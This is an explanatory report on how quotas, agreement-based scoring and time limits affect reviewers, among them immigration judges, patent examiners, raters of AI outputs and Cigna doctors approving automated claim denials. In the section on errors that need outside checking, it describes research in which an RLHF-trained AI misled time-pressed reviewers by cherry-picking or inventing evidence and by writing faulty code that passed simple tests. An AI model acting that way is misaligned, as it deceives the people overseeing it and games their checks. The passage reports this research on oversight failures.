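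The law had also just changed. In June 2018, the attorney general ruled in *Matter of A-B-* that victims of domestic or gang violence would generally not qualify for asylum. Grants of asylum to Central Americans fell at once, mostly because previously lenient judges granted fewer. Hausman and colleagues found no similar drop for Chinese applicants, whose claims seldom involved such violence. They estimated that the ruling led to between 4,300 and 6,200 extra removal orders in the following year. Another ruling, in May 2018, stopped judges from putting cases on hold indefinitely and probably added between 2,900 and 5,900 removal orders.

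These rulings could explain part of what Blasingame and co-authors attribute to the quota, since both would affect lenient judges most. But they also compared only the two months before the quota with the two months after, and still found a large increase. *Matter of A-B-* was already in force throughout that period, and the shutdown hadn't started. A ruling about domestic violence is also a less plausible explanation for extra orders against people who missed their hearings. The study has no comparison group of judges without a quota, so other changes in the autumn of 2018 may have contributed. The quota probably increased removal orders, but by a few percentage points at most, and the attorney general's rulings mattered about as much.

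Neither study shows how many of the extra orders were wrong, and some of the people who received them may have had no legal right to stay. The orders against absent people are more worrying, because the judge may never consider their evidence.

### Scoring judges and replacing them

The Justice Department withdrew the individual targets in October 2021. In September 2025, the second Trump administration set new ones for whole courts. *Case Priorities and Immigration Court Performance Measures* (Owen, 2025), a memo by EOIR's acting director, told courts to complete 95% of cases, with some exceptions, within a year if the person wasn't in detention and within 60 days if they were. The memo defended the old target by noting that judges completed about 958 cases each in the 2024 fiscal year without a target. But EOIR counts a case as complete even when a judge simply ends the proceedings, so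 the average doesn't show how many contested asylum claims a judge can properly decide in a year.

Output then rose well above the old quota. EOIR (2026) announced that the courts had completed nearly 974,000 cases, a record, in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. That is roughly 1,300 for each of the 753 permanent judges listed at the end of that year in EOIR's *Immigration Judge (IJ) Hiring* (2026), though temporary judges and judges who left during the year did some of the work.

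Asylum grants became rare over the same period. In June 2026, judges denied 94% of asylum claims, according to *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026), a report by TRAC, a nonprofit that analyses government data. The share of claims granted had already fallen from more than 50% to 32% during Joe Biden's presidency, and judges had no individual quota for most of that time.

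The administration has also changed who the judges are. TRAC counted 279 immigration judges who resigned or lost their jobs in fiscal years 2025 and 2026, or 38% of those serving before. Of the 743 judges who decided asylum cases in fiscal year 2026, 43% had been serving before Donald Trump returned to office.

Replacing judges can change a court's grant rate as much as pressuring them does. Suppose a court has 100 judges with equal caseloads. Half of them grant 50% of asylum claims and the other half grant 10%, so the court grants 30% overall. If the government dismisses the generous half and hires 50 judges who grant 10%, the court's rate falls to 10%, although no individual judge's rate has changed. The court's rate would also fall to 10% if the generous judges kept their jobs but started granting only 10%. Only records of individual judges can show which happened.

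In the real courts, some judges seem to have been replaced and others seem to have changed how they decide cases. TRAC looked at 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout the period from 2021 to 2026. Three-quarters of them denied a larger share of claims in 2026 than in 2021, and the average increase was 33 percentage points. Replacement can't explain that increase, though changes in the law or in the cases they heard might. These judges may also have changed more than those who left would have, because the ones who left may include judges who kept granting asylum.

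Dismissals can also influence the judges who remain. For *Deportations Are Spiking. Judges Say Their Hands Are Being Forced*, Katz (2026) interviewed one serving judge and three who had recently lost their jobs. The serving judge said colleagues now understood that they could lose their jobs for following the law if it conflicted with current policy. This resembles error liability, except that the "error" is a decision the employer dislikes. Four interviews can't show how common this fear is, and three of the judges had a reason to resent the department. But according to Owen's memo, performance evaluations don't limit the attorney general's power to decide who remains a judge, so even judges with good scores have grounds for the fear.

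Scheduling has also added pressure. The Associated Press' *Breakneck pace in immigration courts is driving up deportation orders* (2026) describes "mega" hearings, where one judge has more than 50 cases in a day. The courts held more than 1,300 of these in June 2026, nearly three times as many as a year earlier. Many people now get little more than a month to prepare, down from about six. One Texas judge had about 90 cases in a day and ran out of time, even though most took less than five minutes. More than 20 people didn't appear. Short notice and crowded hearings can raise the number of removal orders even if judges feel no fear and have no personal target.

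The same distinction matters for people who rate AI outputs. When a platform removes raters with low agreement scores, average agreement rises even if the remaining raters judge as they did before. A researcher would have to follow the same raters over time to find out whether the score changed anyone's judgment.

### Patent examiners with less time

The US patent office shows more directly what happens when the same people get less time for each decision. Its examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application. The office presumes that an application meets the legal requirements, so it expects examiners to grant the patent unless they find a reason to refuse it in the time available.

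Each promotion on the pay scale cuts the time a patent examiner gets per application by 10% to 15%. Examiners at the top get about half as long as those at the bottom. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through these promotions. After a promotion, examiners spent less time searching for earlier inventions that might rule out a patent, and granted more applications.

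Time pressure made patent examiners more likely to grant patents, while it seems to have made immigration judges harsher. In both jobs, it favoured the outcome that took less work. A reviewer who can approve an AI's recommendation with one click but must write an explanation to reject it is in much the same position as the examiner.

IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) reports on research covering 1.4 million patent applications. Examiners at GS-14, one of the highest pay grades, had a grant rate 29% higher than those at GS-7, a much lower grade. The researchers projected that doubling all examiners' time would cut the overall grant rate by 19 percentage points, but the patent office has never tried this.

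Examiners' growing skill at recognising good applications probably doesn't explain the higher grant rate, because experience grows gradually, while the time allowance drops suddenly on promotion. The extra patents also seemed to contain more mistakes, according to JOTWELL, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, when Frakes and Wasserman compared them with foreign patent offices' decisions on the same inventions and looked at later challenges in the United States. A promotion also brings higher pay and may bring less supervision, so the shorter time might not be the only cause. Still, of the studies of quotas and deadlines here, this one has the best evidence that less time led the same people to make more mistakes.

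Correcting these mistakes later is expensive. JOTWELL reports an estimate that giving examiners more time would cost $660 million a year but save more than $900 million on patent applications and lawsuits.

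## Do agreement scores make raters hide their own view?

A rater scored on agreement can notice an error and still lose points for reporting it. This differs from the problem facing patent examiners with too little time, who may miss a reason to refuse a patent. In experiments, people paid for matching each other often reported something other than what they had seen. Those experiments used games, not AI outputs. Paying people to agree may also improve work on questions that have one checkable answer.

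### Percentage agreement and kappa

The simplest agreement score is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It can be high just because one label is very common. Suppose two raters each label the same 100 chatbot answers, and each calls 90 of them safe and 10 harmful. If both assigned their labels at random, they would still agree on about 82 answers, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

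Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how far two raters exceed the chance level:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The table compares two batches of 100 answers on which the raters agree equally often.

| | Mostly safe batch | Evenly mixed batch |
|---|---|---|
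| Both say safe | 82 | 42 |
| Both say harmful | 2 | 42 |
| Raters disagree | 16 | 16 |
| Observed agreement | 84% | 84% |
| Chance agreement | 82% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.11 | 0.68 |

In the mostly safe batch, the raters rarely agree on which answers are harmful, although that is probably what the developer wants to know. A rater who labelled everything safe without reading would match a careful colleague 90% of the time, but their kappa would be zero.

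A task with higher agreement can also have a lower kappa. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of how AI agents persuade, deceive and coerce each other, 247 people rated transcripts of the agents' exchanges, and two people rated each of 53 transcripts. On one set of yes-or-no questions, the two raters agreed 68% of the time, with a kappa of 0.27. When they judged whether an automatic scorer had labelled a passage correctly, they agreed 76% of the time, but kappa fell to 0.14. By the formula above, chance alone would have produced about 56% agreement on the first task and 72% on the second.

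Kappa is harder to interpret when nearly all the ratings are the same. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, reanalysed 15 trained raters' scores for news summaries, most of them written by AI. On factual accuracy, which was scored out of seven, two raters gave the same score 68.5% of the time, but a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses was only 0.50. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attributed the low kappa values to the large number of top scores, so a low kappa doesn't prove that raters were careless. Other measures make different corrections, and James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, explains how to choose among them.

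None of these statistics shows why raters agree. Careful raters who all judge correctly can have a kappa of 1, but so can raters who all pick the longer answer, share a misconception or guess what the others will say.

Hiring more raters doesn't correct an error that most of them share. If 70% of raters make the same mistake about a pair of answers, the majority vote of three raters is wrong 78% of the time, and that of 15 raters is wrong 95% of the time. *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* (Faltings, Pu and colleagues, 2014) describes how such errors can arise. For example, someone who has just classified ten favourable reviews may overlook that the eleventh is unfavourable.

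### Pay for matching when one answer is right

Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), in *Designing incentives for inexpert raters*, tested a range of social and financial incentives on online workers doing content analysis. Most had little effect, but workers were more accurate when they were asked to think about their peers' answers and also had money at stake. If most peers are likely to be right, imagining their answers may prompt a worker to reconsider a hasty first impression.

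Faltings and colleagues summarise two other experiments that support agreement pay. Huang and Fu asked workers to count the nouns in a list of 30 English words. Paying a bonus for matching one randomly chosen worker improved accuracy more than judging the answers against a gold standard. Harris had workers rate job applications, and either rewarded them for agreeing with a human resources expert or punished them for disagreeing. Accuracy improved, most of all with rewards. But if accuracy in that task means matching the expert, workers could have improved by judging the applications better or by guessing better what the expert likes.

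Counting is a cleaner test because the right answer doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Faltings and colleagues asked workers to count the cameras, phones and binoculars in a photo of a crowd. The correct count was 34, but they told some workers, falsely, that such photos contained 60 on average. Each version of the task had up to about 100 participants. The table shows how far the average count was from 34.

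| Pay | No hint | False hint of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cents, no bonus | 1.07 | 5.63 |
| 1 cent, no bonus | 0.15 | 2.84 |
| 1 cent, plus 4 cents for coming within one of another worker's count | 0.35 | 3.34 |

Workers offered the matching bonus had a smaller error than those paid a flat five cents, whether or not they had seen the false hint. With the hint, though, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). Workers paid one cent with no bonus did slightly better than those offered the matching bonus, but they did worse in another version with a correct hint of 34, where their error was 4.26 against 2.42 with the bonus. Faltings and colleagues concluded that bonuses for matching have the best chance of success, but these results support that only weakly. Workers' errors can also cancel out in an average, so a small error doesn't mean that individual workers counted well.

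The false hint still raised the average under the matching bonus. A worker who expects others to rely on the hint earns more by relying on it too.

### Players who reported the wrong sweet

A wrong answer in a counting task may be an honest mistake, so to find out whether people hide what they know, an experimenter has to know what they saw. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) used an online game in which they knew what each player saw. They recruited 1,988 players for 861 games, most lasting 20 rounds.

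In each round, the computer chose one of two houses at random and secretly gave each player a sweet from it. One house gave M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%. The remaining sweets were gummy bears. Each player then told a clown which sweet they had received. The clown couldn't check, and paid each player based on the reports alone. Players couldn't talk to each other, but they saw a summary of everyone's earlier reports.

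In one version, three players each earned $1.50 when their report matched another randomly chosen player's, and $0.10 when it didn't. Their bonus was the average over all rounds. A player who got M&M's could work out that there was a 59% chance another player had them too, so telling the truth paid best as long as the others did the same. Honesty should therefore have been a stable strategy, and if everyone was honest, each would earn about $0.98 a round on average.

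The players could earn $1.50 a round if they all ignored the sweets they received and named the same sweet every time. By the end, all three players were always naming gummy bears in 36% of the games, and all three were honest in fewer than 4%. Gummy bears made up 55% of the sweets, slightly more than M&M's, and players said in the exit survey that they had chosen them for that reason. This is direct evidence of strategic agreement, because the researchers knew which sweet each player received and the players explained why they misreported it.

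In another version, agreeing on M&M's paid more than agreeing on gummy bears, and the share of games in which everyone always named M&M's rose from 8% to about 46%. By contrast, when 411 people played alone for a flat $0.90 a round, two-thirds reported truthfully throughout.

Gao and colleagues then tried two payment rules that paid less for unanimous reports. Players rarely settled on a common answer under these rules, but no game ended with everyone telling the truth. Under one rule, more than half of the players reported almost at random, perhaps because the rule was complicated and they couldn't work out what it rewarded.

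The game made misreporting easier than rating work does. The instructions said that players could claim to have either sweet, and the same few people met repeatedly. People on flat pay also played alone, so their results may reflect the lack of other players as well as the difference in pay. Faltings and colleagues objected that the game required no real effort, unlike most paid tasks. This matters especially for the flat-pay result, because a player could see the sweet at a glance, while an honest rater has to read two long answers. Flat pay might lead to careless ratings even if it produces honest reports of sweets.

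In an older experiment, Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, gave each participant a private clue about which of two possibilities was true. The participants then announced their decisions one after another. If the first two people announce A, a third whose clue points to B may reasonably trust them and say A as well. The fourth person then learns nothing new from the third announcement, and an early mistake can spread to later participants. Economists call this an information cascade.

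Hung and Plott saw cascades when they paid people for being right, and substantial cascades when they paid more for matching the majority than for being right. Cascades became much rarer when everyone's pay depended on whether the majority was right. Under that rule, someone who reports their own clue gives the group more information, even if the clue is misleading. Because cascades also occurred when people were paid for being right, following others doesn't by itself prove that someone wants a reward for agreement.

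The size of the reference group also affects how much a rater loses by dissenting. *Learning to Incentivize* (2016) distinguishes between bonuses for matching one randomly chosen worker and bonuses for matching the majority of the others. In the earlier ibuprofen example, where Dana was matched with one peer, her honest answer earned three cents on average and the faulty one earned seven. If she had to match the majority of nine peers, each 70% likely to choose the faulty answer, the honest answer would earn about one cent on average and the faulty one about nine. A larger group gives a steadier measure of popular opinion, but Dana loses more money by disagreeing with it.

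Pay can also make answers less varied without anyone misreporting their view. In *Tuning the Diversity of Open-Ended Responses from the Crowd* (2014), 111 workers saw five images and could propose a description, vote for an existing one or abstain. Workers proposed something new 39% of the time when a proposal paid 20 cents and a vote paid 4, and 25% of the time when they paid 12 and 5. As pay for voting rose, every image ended up with a single description. The voters may have liked the descriptions they chose, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone hid an opinion.

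### Raters of AI outputs

None of the participants in these experiments rated chatbots professionally. The idea that commercial raters agree strategically is an inference from their incentives and from how people behave in games. The Outlier worker who was marked down by a less expert checker had an incentive to agree, but that account doesn't show that the worker started submitting answers they didn't believe.

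Some scoring rules treat admitting doubt as a failure to agree. *Minority Reports* (2025), a study of the cost and quality of data labelling, counts a response as a "minority report" if it contradicts the majority or if the worker answers "can't solve". The study's theory compares responses with the truth, but its experiments compare them with the majority vote, because that is the label a platform has. A worker who recognises that a question is unanswerable gets the same mark as one who answers it wrongly. If pay depended on that mark, the worker would do better to guess.

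Harsh raters could face similar pressure. In the summary ratings, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found that most raters gave many sevens, especially for factual accuracy and coherence, while three were more severe. An agreement score would give those three a reason to give more sevens, whether or not the summaries deserved them. It would also count consistent strictness as poor judgment. When a statistical model adjusted for each rater's habits, two AI systems trained on human feedback rose to the top of the ranking, above the system that had led on raw scores. The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily the true one, but it shows that strictness alone can change which system appears best.

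Finding out whether raters on a commercial platform conform would require comparing the same person's reports with and without the reward for agreement. The platform's agreement rate isn't enough, because it may be high when the instructions are clear, the items are easy, or the platform has removed people who disagreed. Raters who are trying to conform may also have low agreement because they guess wrongly about what others will say.

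### When several answers are defensible

A photo of a crowd shows a definite number of phones, but some judgments about AI outputs have no single right answer.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested whether disagreement comes from the items or from the way researchers ask about them. They took 720 pairs of chatbot answers from a public Anthropic dataset and had 33 people on a graduate computer science course judge them twice. In one format, the raters scored each answer from one to five. In the other, they chose the better answer and said how much better it was. Two people judged each pair.

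When the two raters chose directly, they gave the same verdict 59% of the time, with a kappa of 0.40. When Dsouza and Kovatchev inferred preferences from the raters' separate scores, the figures were 54% and 0.38. A rater's direct choice matched the preference inferred from that rater's own scores only 60% of the time. Most of the mismatches involved a tie in one format, and full reversals made up about 12% of all comparisons. These raters were about as inconsistent with themselves as with each other, so scoring them on agreement would have penalized them for differences that came partly from the question format.

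The pairs that split raters badly were mostly different in the two formats, with an overlap of about a quarter. Dropping the badly split pairs raised kappa for direct choices from 0.40 to 0.64, and Dsouza and Kovatchev considered the remaining data high quality. But some improvement was inevitable, because they chose which pairs to drop by how much raters disagreed. Many of those pairs would also have caused no serious disagreement in the other format.

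Researchers can raise an agreement score by removing dissenting raters or labels, and readers can't tell from the score what was removed. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) goes too far in claiming that high scores require this, since raters also agree when an item is easy.

A single rater may think that two answers are both reasonable. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when such a rater has to choose one. Suppose 100 people rate a comment that half of them consider clearly toxic and the other half clearly harmless. Another 100 rate a comment that all of them think could fairly go either way, and each picks an answer at random. Both comments end up with a split of about 50 to 50, so the split doesn't show whether the raters disagree or are unsure.

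Guerdan and colleagues proved that, in their model, raters' original opinions can't be worked out from such forced choices unless the task tells raters what to do when several answers fit. Adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable would solve the problem for this example. Another solution is to let raters mark every answer they consider reasonable.

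The researchers then tested eight AI models as judges of other systems' outputs on 11 rating tasks. On a toxicity task, the model that agreed best with people's full sets of reasonable answers came seventh out of eight when people had to choose only one answer. The model that ranked first under forced choice was 30% less consistent with human decisions than the best model. A developer who trusted the forced choices would have picked the wrong AI judge, even if every rater had been honest.

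An agreement reward could make this loss worse. A rater who considers both answers reasonable might otherwise pick either, but the reward gives them a reason to pick the more popular one. The 50-50 split could become near-unanimous without anyone submitting an answer they thought was wrong.

The number of raters limits how much disagreement a developer can see. Suppose 70% of people would call an answer safe and 30% would call it harmful. Three randomly chosen raters will all say "safe" 34% of the time, so the answer will look uncontroversial. Another 22% of the time, at least two will say "harmful", and the majority vote will contradict what most people think. If a platform scores each rater against the other two, a rater may therefore lose points because of who else was assigned the item.

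Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, describe Google research that simulated the trade-off between rating more items and using more raters per item. The simulations used large sets of real ratings, including ratings of 107,620 social media comments. The researchers found that one, three or five raters per item are often too few for repeatable comparisons between AI models, and that capturing the range of opinion often takes more than ten. To check only whether a model matches the majority, adding items helps more than adding raters. About 1,000 ratings in total can be enough if researchers divide them well between items and raters.

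Small groups are especially easy to miss. If a group makes up 10% of the available raters, a random panel of three will include nobody from it 73% of the time, and a panel of 15 will miss it 21% of the time. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a method for separating careless answers from real differences between groups. In simulations, the method needed more ratings per item to recover the opinions of smaller groups. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that most of the demographic groups it studied considered some content unsafe even though the majority had labelled it safe. A model trained only on majority labels won't learn about those objections.

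Majority voting discards minority answers after raters have submitted them, so a developer who keeps the individual ratings can still recover those answers. If raters withhold minority answers to raise their agreement scores, the developer has no record of them.

### Talking through a disagreement

Raters can also reach agreement by explaining their answers to each other. A vote gives Dana's judgment about ibuprofen the same weight as a guess. In a discussion, she can point to the class of drug that the longer answer gets wrong, and the other raters can check it. If they change their answers because she is right, the agreement reflects knowledge that only Dana had at first.

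*Cicero* (2018) describes a system for this kind of discussion, tested with workers on Amazon's online labour market. In one task, workers identified relationships described in a text and earned five cents for an answer, five cents for a justification and 50 cents for a discussion, whether or not they reached agreement. In a second task, based on the word game Codenames, workers earned 50 cents for taking part in a discussion and another 25 cents if they held the correct answer at the end, so those who were right from the start had no financial reason to give in.

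If the same group had to reach agreement quickly, or if a supervisor had already announced a view, Dana could save time or avoid a bad mark by going along with a wrong answer. Raters can also shift towards other people's answers just from seeing them, before anyone gives a reason. Employers can limit this by collecting each rater's answer and justification before the discussion starts. Only those first answers give a useful agreement statistic, because a kappa calculated after the discussion would mostly measure how well the raters had persuaded each other.

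## What do reviewers of AI miss when they must work fast?

Researchers have tested the effect of haste by limiting the time people have to judge AI outputs or use AI advice. These experiments control the pace directly, which the studies of courts could not do, but the participants had no job at stake.

### Logic puzzles with a 60-second timer

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked people to prescribe medicines to sick aliens. Each puzzle listed an alien's symptoms and a set of rules for treating them. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. About half saw a timer that allowed 60 seconds per puzzle and turned red when it ran out, though they could keep going.

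In the table, accuracy gives half marks for the second-best medicine, and "bad advice" means any recommendation other than the best medicine.

| | Accuracy without timer | Accuracy with timer | Bad advice followed without timer | Bad advice followed with timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 51% | – | – |
| Advice shown with the puzzle | 77% | 74% | 41% | 59% |
| Advice shown after a first answer | 79% | 76% | 36% | 44% |

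When the advice came with the puzzle, the timer cut the average time from 76 to 41 seconds. People followed bad advice 18 percentage points more often, but their accuracy barely fell because only 40% of the advice was bad. The increase therefore affected about seven puzzles in a hundred, and some of those still earned half marks. The AI alone would have scored 70%, and people added seven points to that without the timer and four with it. A manager who tracked only accuracy would hardly notice that reviewers were missing more of the bad advice they were there to catch.

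An earlier experiment with 159 people found no clear increase in how often they followed bad advice under time pressure. Participants alternated between timed and untimed five-minute blocks, and once they had worked against the timer, they kept working fast without it. If reviewers do the same at work, relaxing a time limit may not make them careful again right away.

### Ten seconds to estimate a tumour

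In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate on screen. For half the images, a countdown gave them ten seconds. A common DNA test needs at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as wrong if it fell on the wrong side of that threshold.

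In 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert who had been right when working alone switched to the wrong side along with the AI. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and in the same number without it. The mistaken estimates missed the truth by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but with so few cases the difference could be chance. Some experts might also have changed their answers after two weeks even without the AI, and the experiment had no comparison group to show how many.

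The evidence that the experts relied more on the AI under the countdown is firmer. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), they averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. The AI still helped overall. Under the countdown, the experts' average error was 15.3 points alone and 12.2 with the AI.

*Offloading Score* (2026) treats the finding that time pressure increases reliance on outside tools as robust enough to validate a new measure of reliance on AI. But *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an earlier finding that people were more likely to switch from their first answer to the AI's when they had more time to decide. The order probably matters, because accepting the advice is the quickest option when it comes first, while someone who has already answered can save time by keeping their answer. A rushed benefits officer is therefore at greater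 risk of accepting an AI's mistaken refusal if they see it before opening the file.

### Errors that need outside checking

The alien puzzles put all the necessary information on the screen. Similarly, a reviewer can spot a contradiction or a wrong sum in an AI output by reading it closely. But an invented study looks the same as a real one until the reviewer searches for it. Reviewers in a hurry can skip that search, so they are likely to miss nearly all errors of this kind.

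In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested reviewers on long texts and on code. In the reading task, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a passage was correct, while an AI argued for one of them. The passages were roughly 3,700 words long and would take about 15 minutes to read. In two versions of the test, reviewers accepted 41% and 47% of the AI's wrong answers. After the researchers trained the AI with a reward model, those figures rose to 65% and 70%. The trained AI sometimes picked evidence selectively from the passage or made it up, and reviewers had little time to check.

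In the coding task, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. In a pilot, they wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, all with simple inputs. After training, the AI produced more faulty programs that passed such tests, and the share of wrong programs that the students accepted rose by 18 percentage points.

People without a time limit had used the same passages to determine the correct answers to the reading questions, so the passages contained the evidence reviewers needed. But all the reviewers in the experiment had the same time limit, so the experiment doesn't show how many errors they missed because of it. A direct test would give the same long answers to people with and without a limit. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), a study of how well people detect errors in AI answers of different lengths, did not control reading time and recommends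 time-limited experiments.

Reviewers can miss fake references when they don't check outside the text. GPTZero, a company that detects AI-written text, scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and found 100 fabricated citations in 53 of them. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026). In a survey reported in *GhostCite* (2026), 23 of 30 reviewers said they didn't check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a fake one. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that 79% of non-existent citations get past the moderators of a large online archive of papers, though auditing reference lists isn't part of the moderators' job.

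If looking up a reference takes two minutes, checking all 50 in a paper takes an hour and forty minutes. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026), an interview study, attributes overlooked citations to limited time or expertise. Nobody timed these reviewers, and habit may explain the missed fake citations as well as haste does.

### When extra time adds little

In the alien experiment, where patient work solves the puzzles, people without AI were 15 percentage points more accurate when they had no timer. The pathologists gained much less from extra time. Without AI, removing the countdown reduced their average error only from 15.3 points to 13.6. Estimating a percentage by eye depends more on skill than on patience, and few people would count every cell even if they had the time.

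Extra time may also help less when the AI's answer is available from the start. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people seven documents about a polluted water supply and asked whether the city should accept the polluter's offer. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay, which the researchers scored mainly by counting valid arguments. Without a chatbot, the average score rose from 2.8 with 10 minutes to 5.8 with 30. With a chatbot throughout, it rose only from 3.5 to 4.7. People who had 30 minutes but could use the chatbot only for the last 10 averaged 5.8.

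Participants in this experiment had to judge their sources, as a reviewer of AI answers must, though they weren't looking for the chatbot's errors. Those who had 30 minutes and constant access to the chatbot correctly rated the trustworthiness of 34% of the documents, about the same as guessing among the three possible ratings. People without the chatbot rated 44% correctly.

Reviewers may also spend extra time without checking more closely. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short files, with up to ten minutes for each. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI-generated. Participants looked longer at the labelled code, by up to 60% for the more complex parts, but their eye movements didn't indicate closer inspection. The researchers had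 planted faults in the files but didn't measure how many the participants found.

*Raising the Stakes* (2025) found that people who deliberated longer rejected more of an AI's wrong advice, but also more of its correct advice. They chose their own pace, so people who were already unsure may have taken longer. Even users with no deadline often don't check an AI's references. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that users of chatbots that give references hovered over or clicked them less than 25% of the time on every system, yet most were satisfied with the answers.

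None of these experiments compared the benefit of extra time for experts and for laypeople. The difference probably depends on the type of error. With ten more minutes, a layperson could discover that a cited study doesn't exist, but might still miss that a drug dose is wrong for someone with kidney disease, because they may not know that kidney function affects the right dose.

### Time limits, quotas and piece rates

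A time limit caps the time for each item, a quota sets the number of items to finish in a period, and a piece rate pays a fixed sum per item. These can affect the same reviewer differently. Suppose a reviewer has an hour to check twelve AI outputs. Ten need three minutes each and two need fifteen each, which takes the full hour.

| Rule | What happens to the two hard outputs |
|---|---|
| Time limit of five minutes per output | The reviewer can't check them fully, even with 20 minutes left over at the end |
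| Quota of twelve outputs an hour | The reviewer can check them fully by using the time saved on easy ones |
| Piece rate of $1 per output | The reviewer can check them fully, but spending three minutes on each would free enough time to earn $8 more |

A quota can still do harm if it is too high for the total work, as in the earlier example of skims and full checks. It also lets people put work off, as Croatian judges did until the end of the month. Under a piece rate, the damage depends on how much the reviewer needs the money and whether anyone checks the work. The rules also overlap in practice. Google's raters who got five minutes' pay however long a task took were effectively on a piece rate, though their employer called it a time allowance.

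The experiments tested time limits, so they don't establish the effects of quotas or piece rates. The limits also differed: the timer in the alien task was only a prompt to hurry, while the essay software moved people on when time ran out. Wen and colleagues combined a time limit with payment per item, paying $3 for a correct judgment on the reading task and $1.50 for an incorrect one. Rosbach and colleagues point out that time pressure in hospitals usually comes from the number of cases, not a countdown, so their experts might behave differently at work.

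### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, were approving a computer's decisions in bulk. Cigna's PxDx software compared the diagnosis on a claim with a list of conditions for which Cigna covered the test or treatment claimed. If the diagnosis wasn't on the list, the software marked the claim for refusal and a company doctor signed off. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

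One doctor refused 121,000 claims in those two months. A former Cigna doctor said submitting 50 at a time took ten seconds. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how quickly they had cleared these cases. That doesn't prove the scorecards made careful doctors careless, because Cigna had designed the process to avoid the cost of opening the files. The executive who developed the system said no doctor or nurse reviewed the claims at all.

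Cigna's targets for other decisions better illustrate the pressure on people who do read files. A follow-up investigation, reposted by PNHP, a physicians' group, found that Cigna's dashboards in early 2022 listed a "handle time" of four minutes for deciding whether to approve care in advance. A former employee recalled doctors complaining that they couldn't do a good job in that time. The investigation didn't measure how many wrong decisions resulted.

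When a hurried reviewer makes an error, a second reviewer can miss it too, as happened to Nick van Terheyden, a physician insured through Cigna. Cigna refused to pay $350 for his vitamin D test, although the test had confirmed a deficiency. When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer then read his records and found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid. Few such errors would come to light, because Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal.

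Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. Cigna Healthcare (2023) said that PxDx was simple code-matching software, not AI, and covered about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It said that the company automatically paid the vast majority of claims that went through PxDx, and that the refusals made up less than 1% of all its claims. It added that patients had already received their treatment and most faced no extra cost. Cigna also said that the federal agency running Medicare used a similar process, but ProPublica reported that Medicare's automatic system blocks wrongly coded claims without rejecting payment on medical grounds. Whether or not PxDx counts as AI, the doctors were like reviewers who accept a machine's recommendation without reading it.

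Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who merely rubber-stamped the software's output would struggle to comply with state law. Lawmakers have since begun to scrutinize AI more generally. NFP, a benefits consultancy, reports that several state legislatures have considered rules on AI in coverage decisions, and that a US Senate committee linked AI-based claims software to a surge in denials of care after hospital stays.

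Customers sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they alleged that its doctors had used PxDx to refuse thousands of claims without meaningful medical review. In March 2025, a federal judge let part of the suit proceed but dismissed the claims for denied benefits, allowing the plaintiffs to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). The judge also agreed with Cigna that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had refused their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

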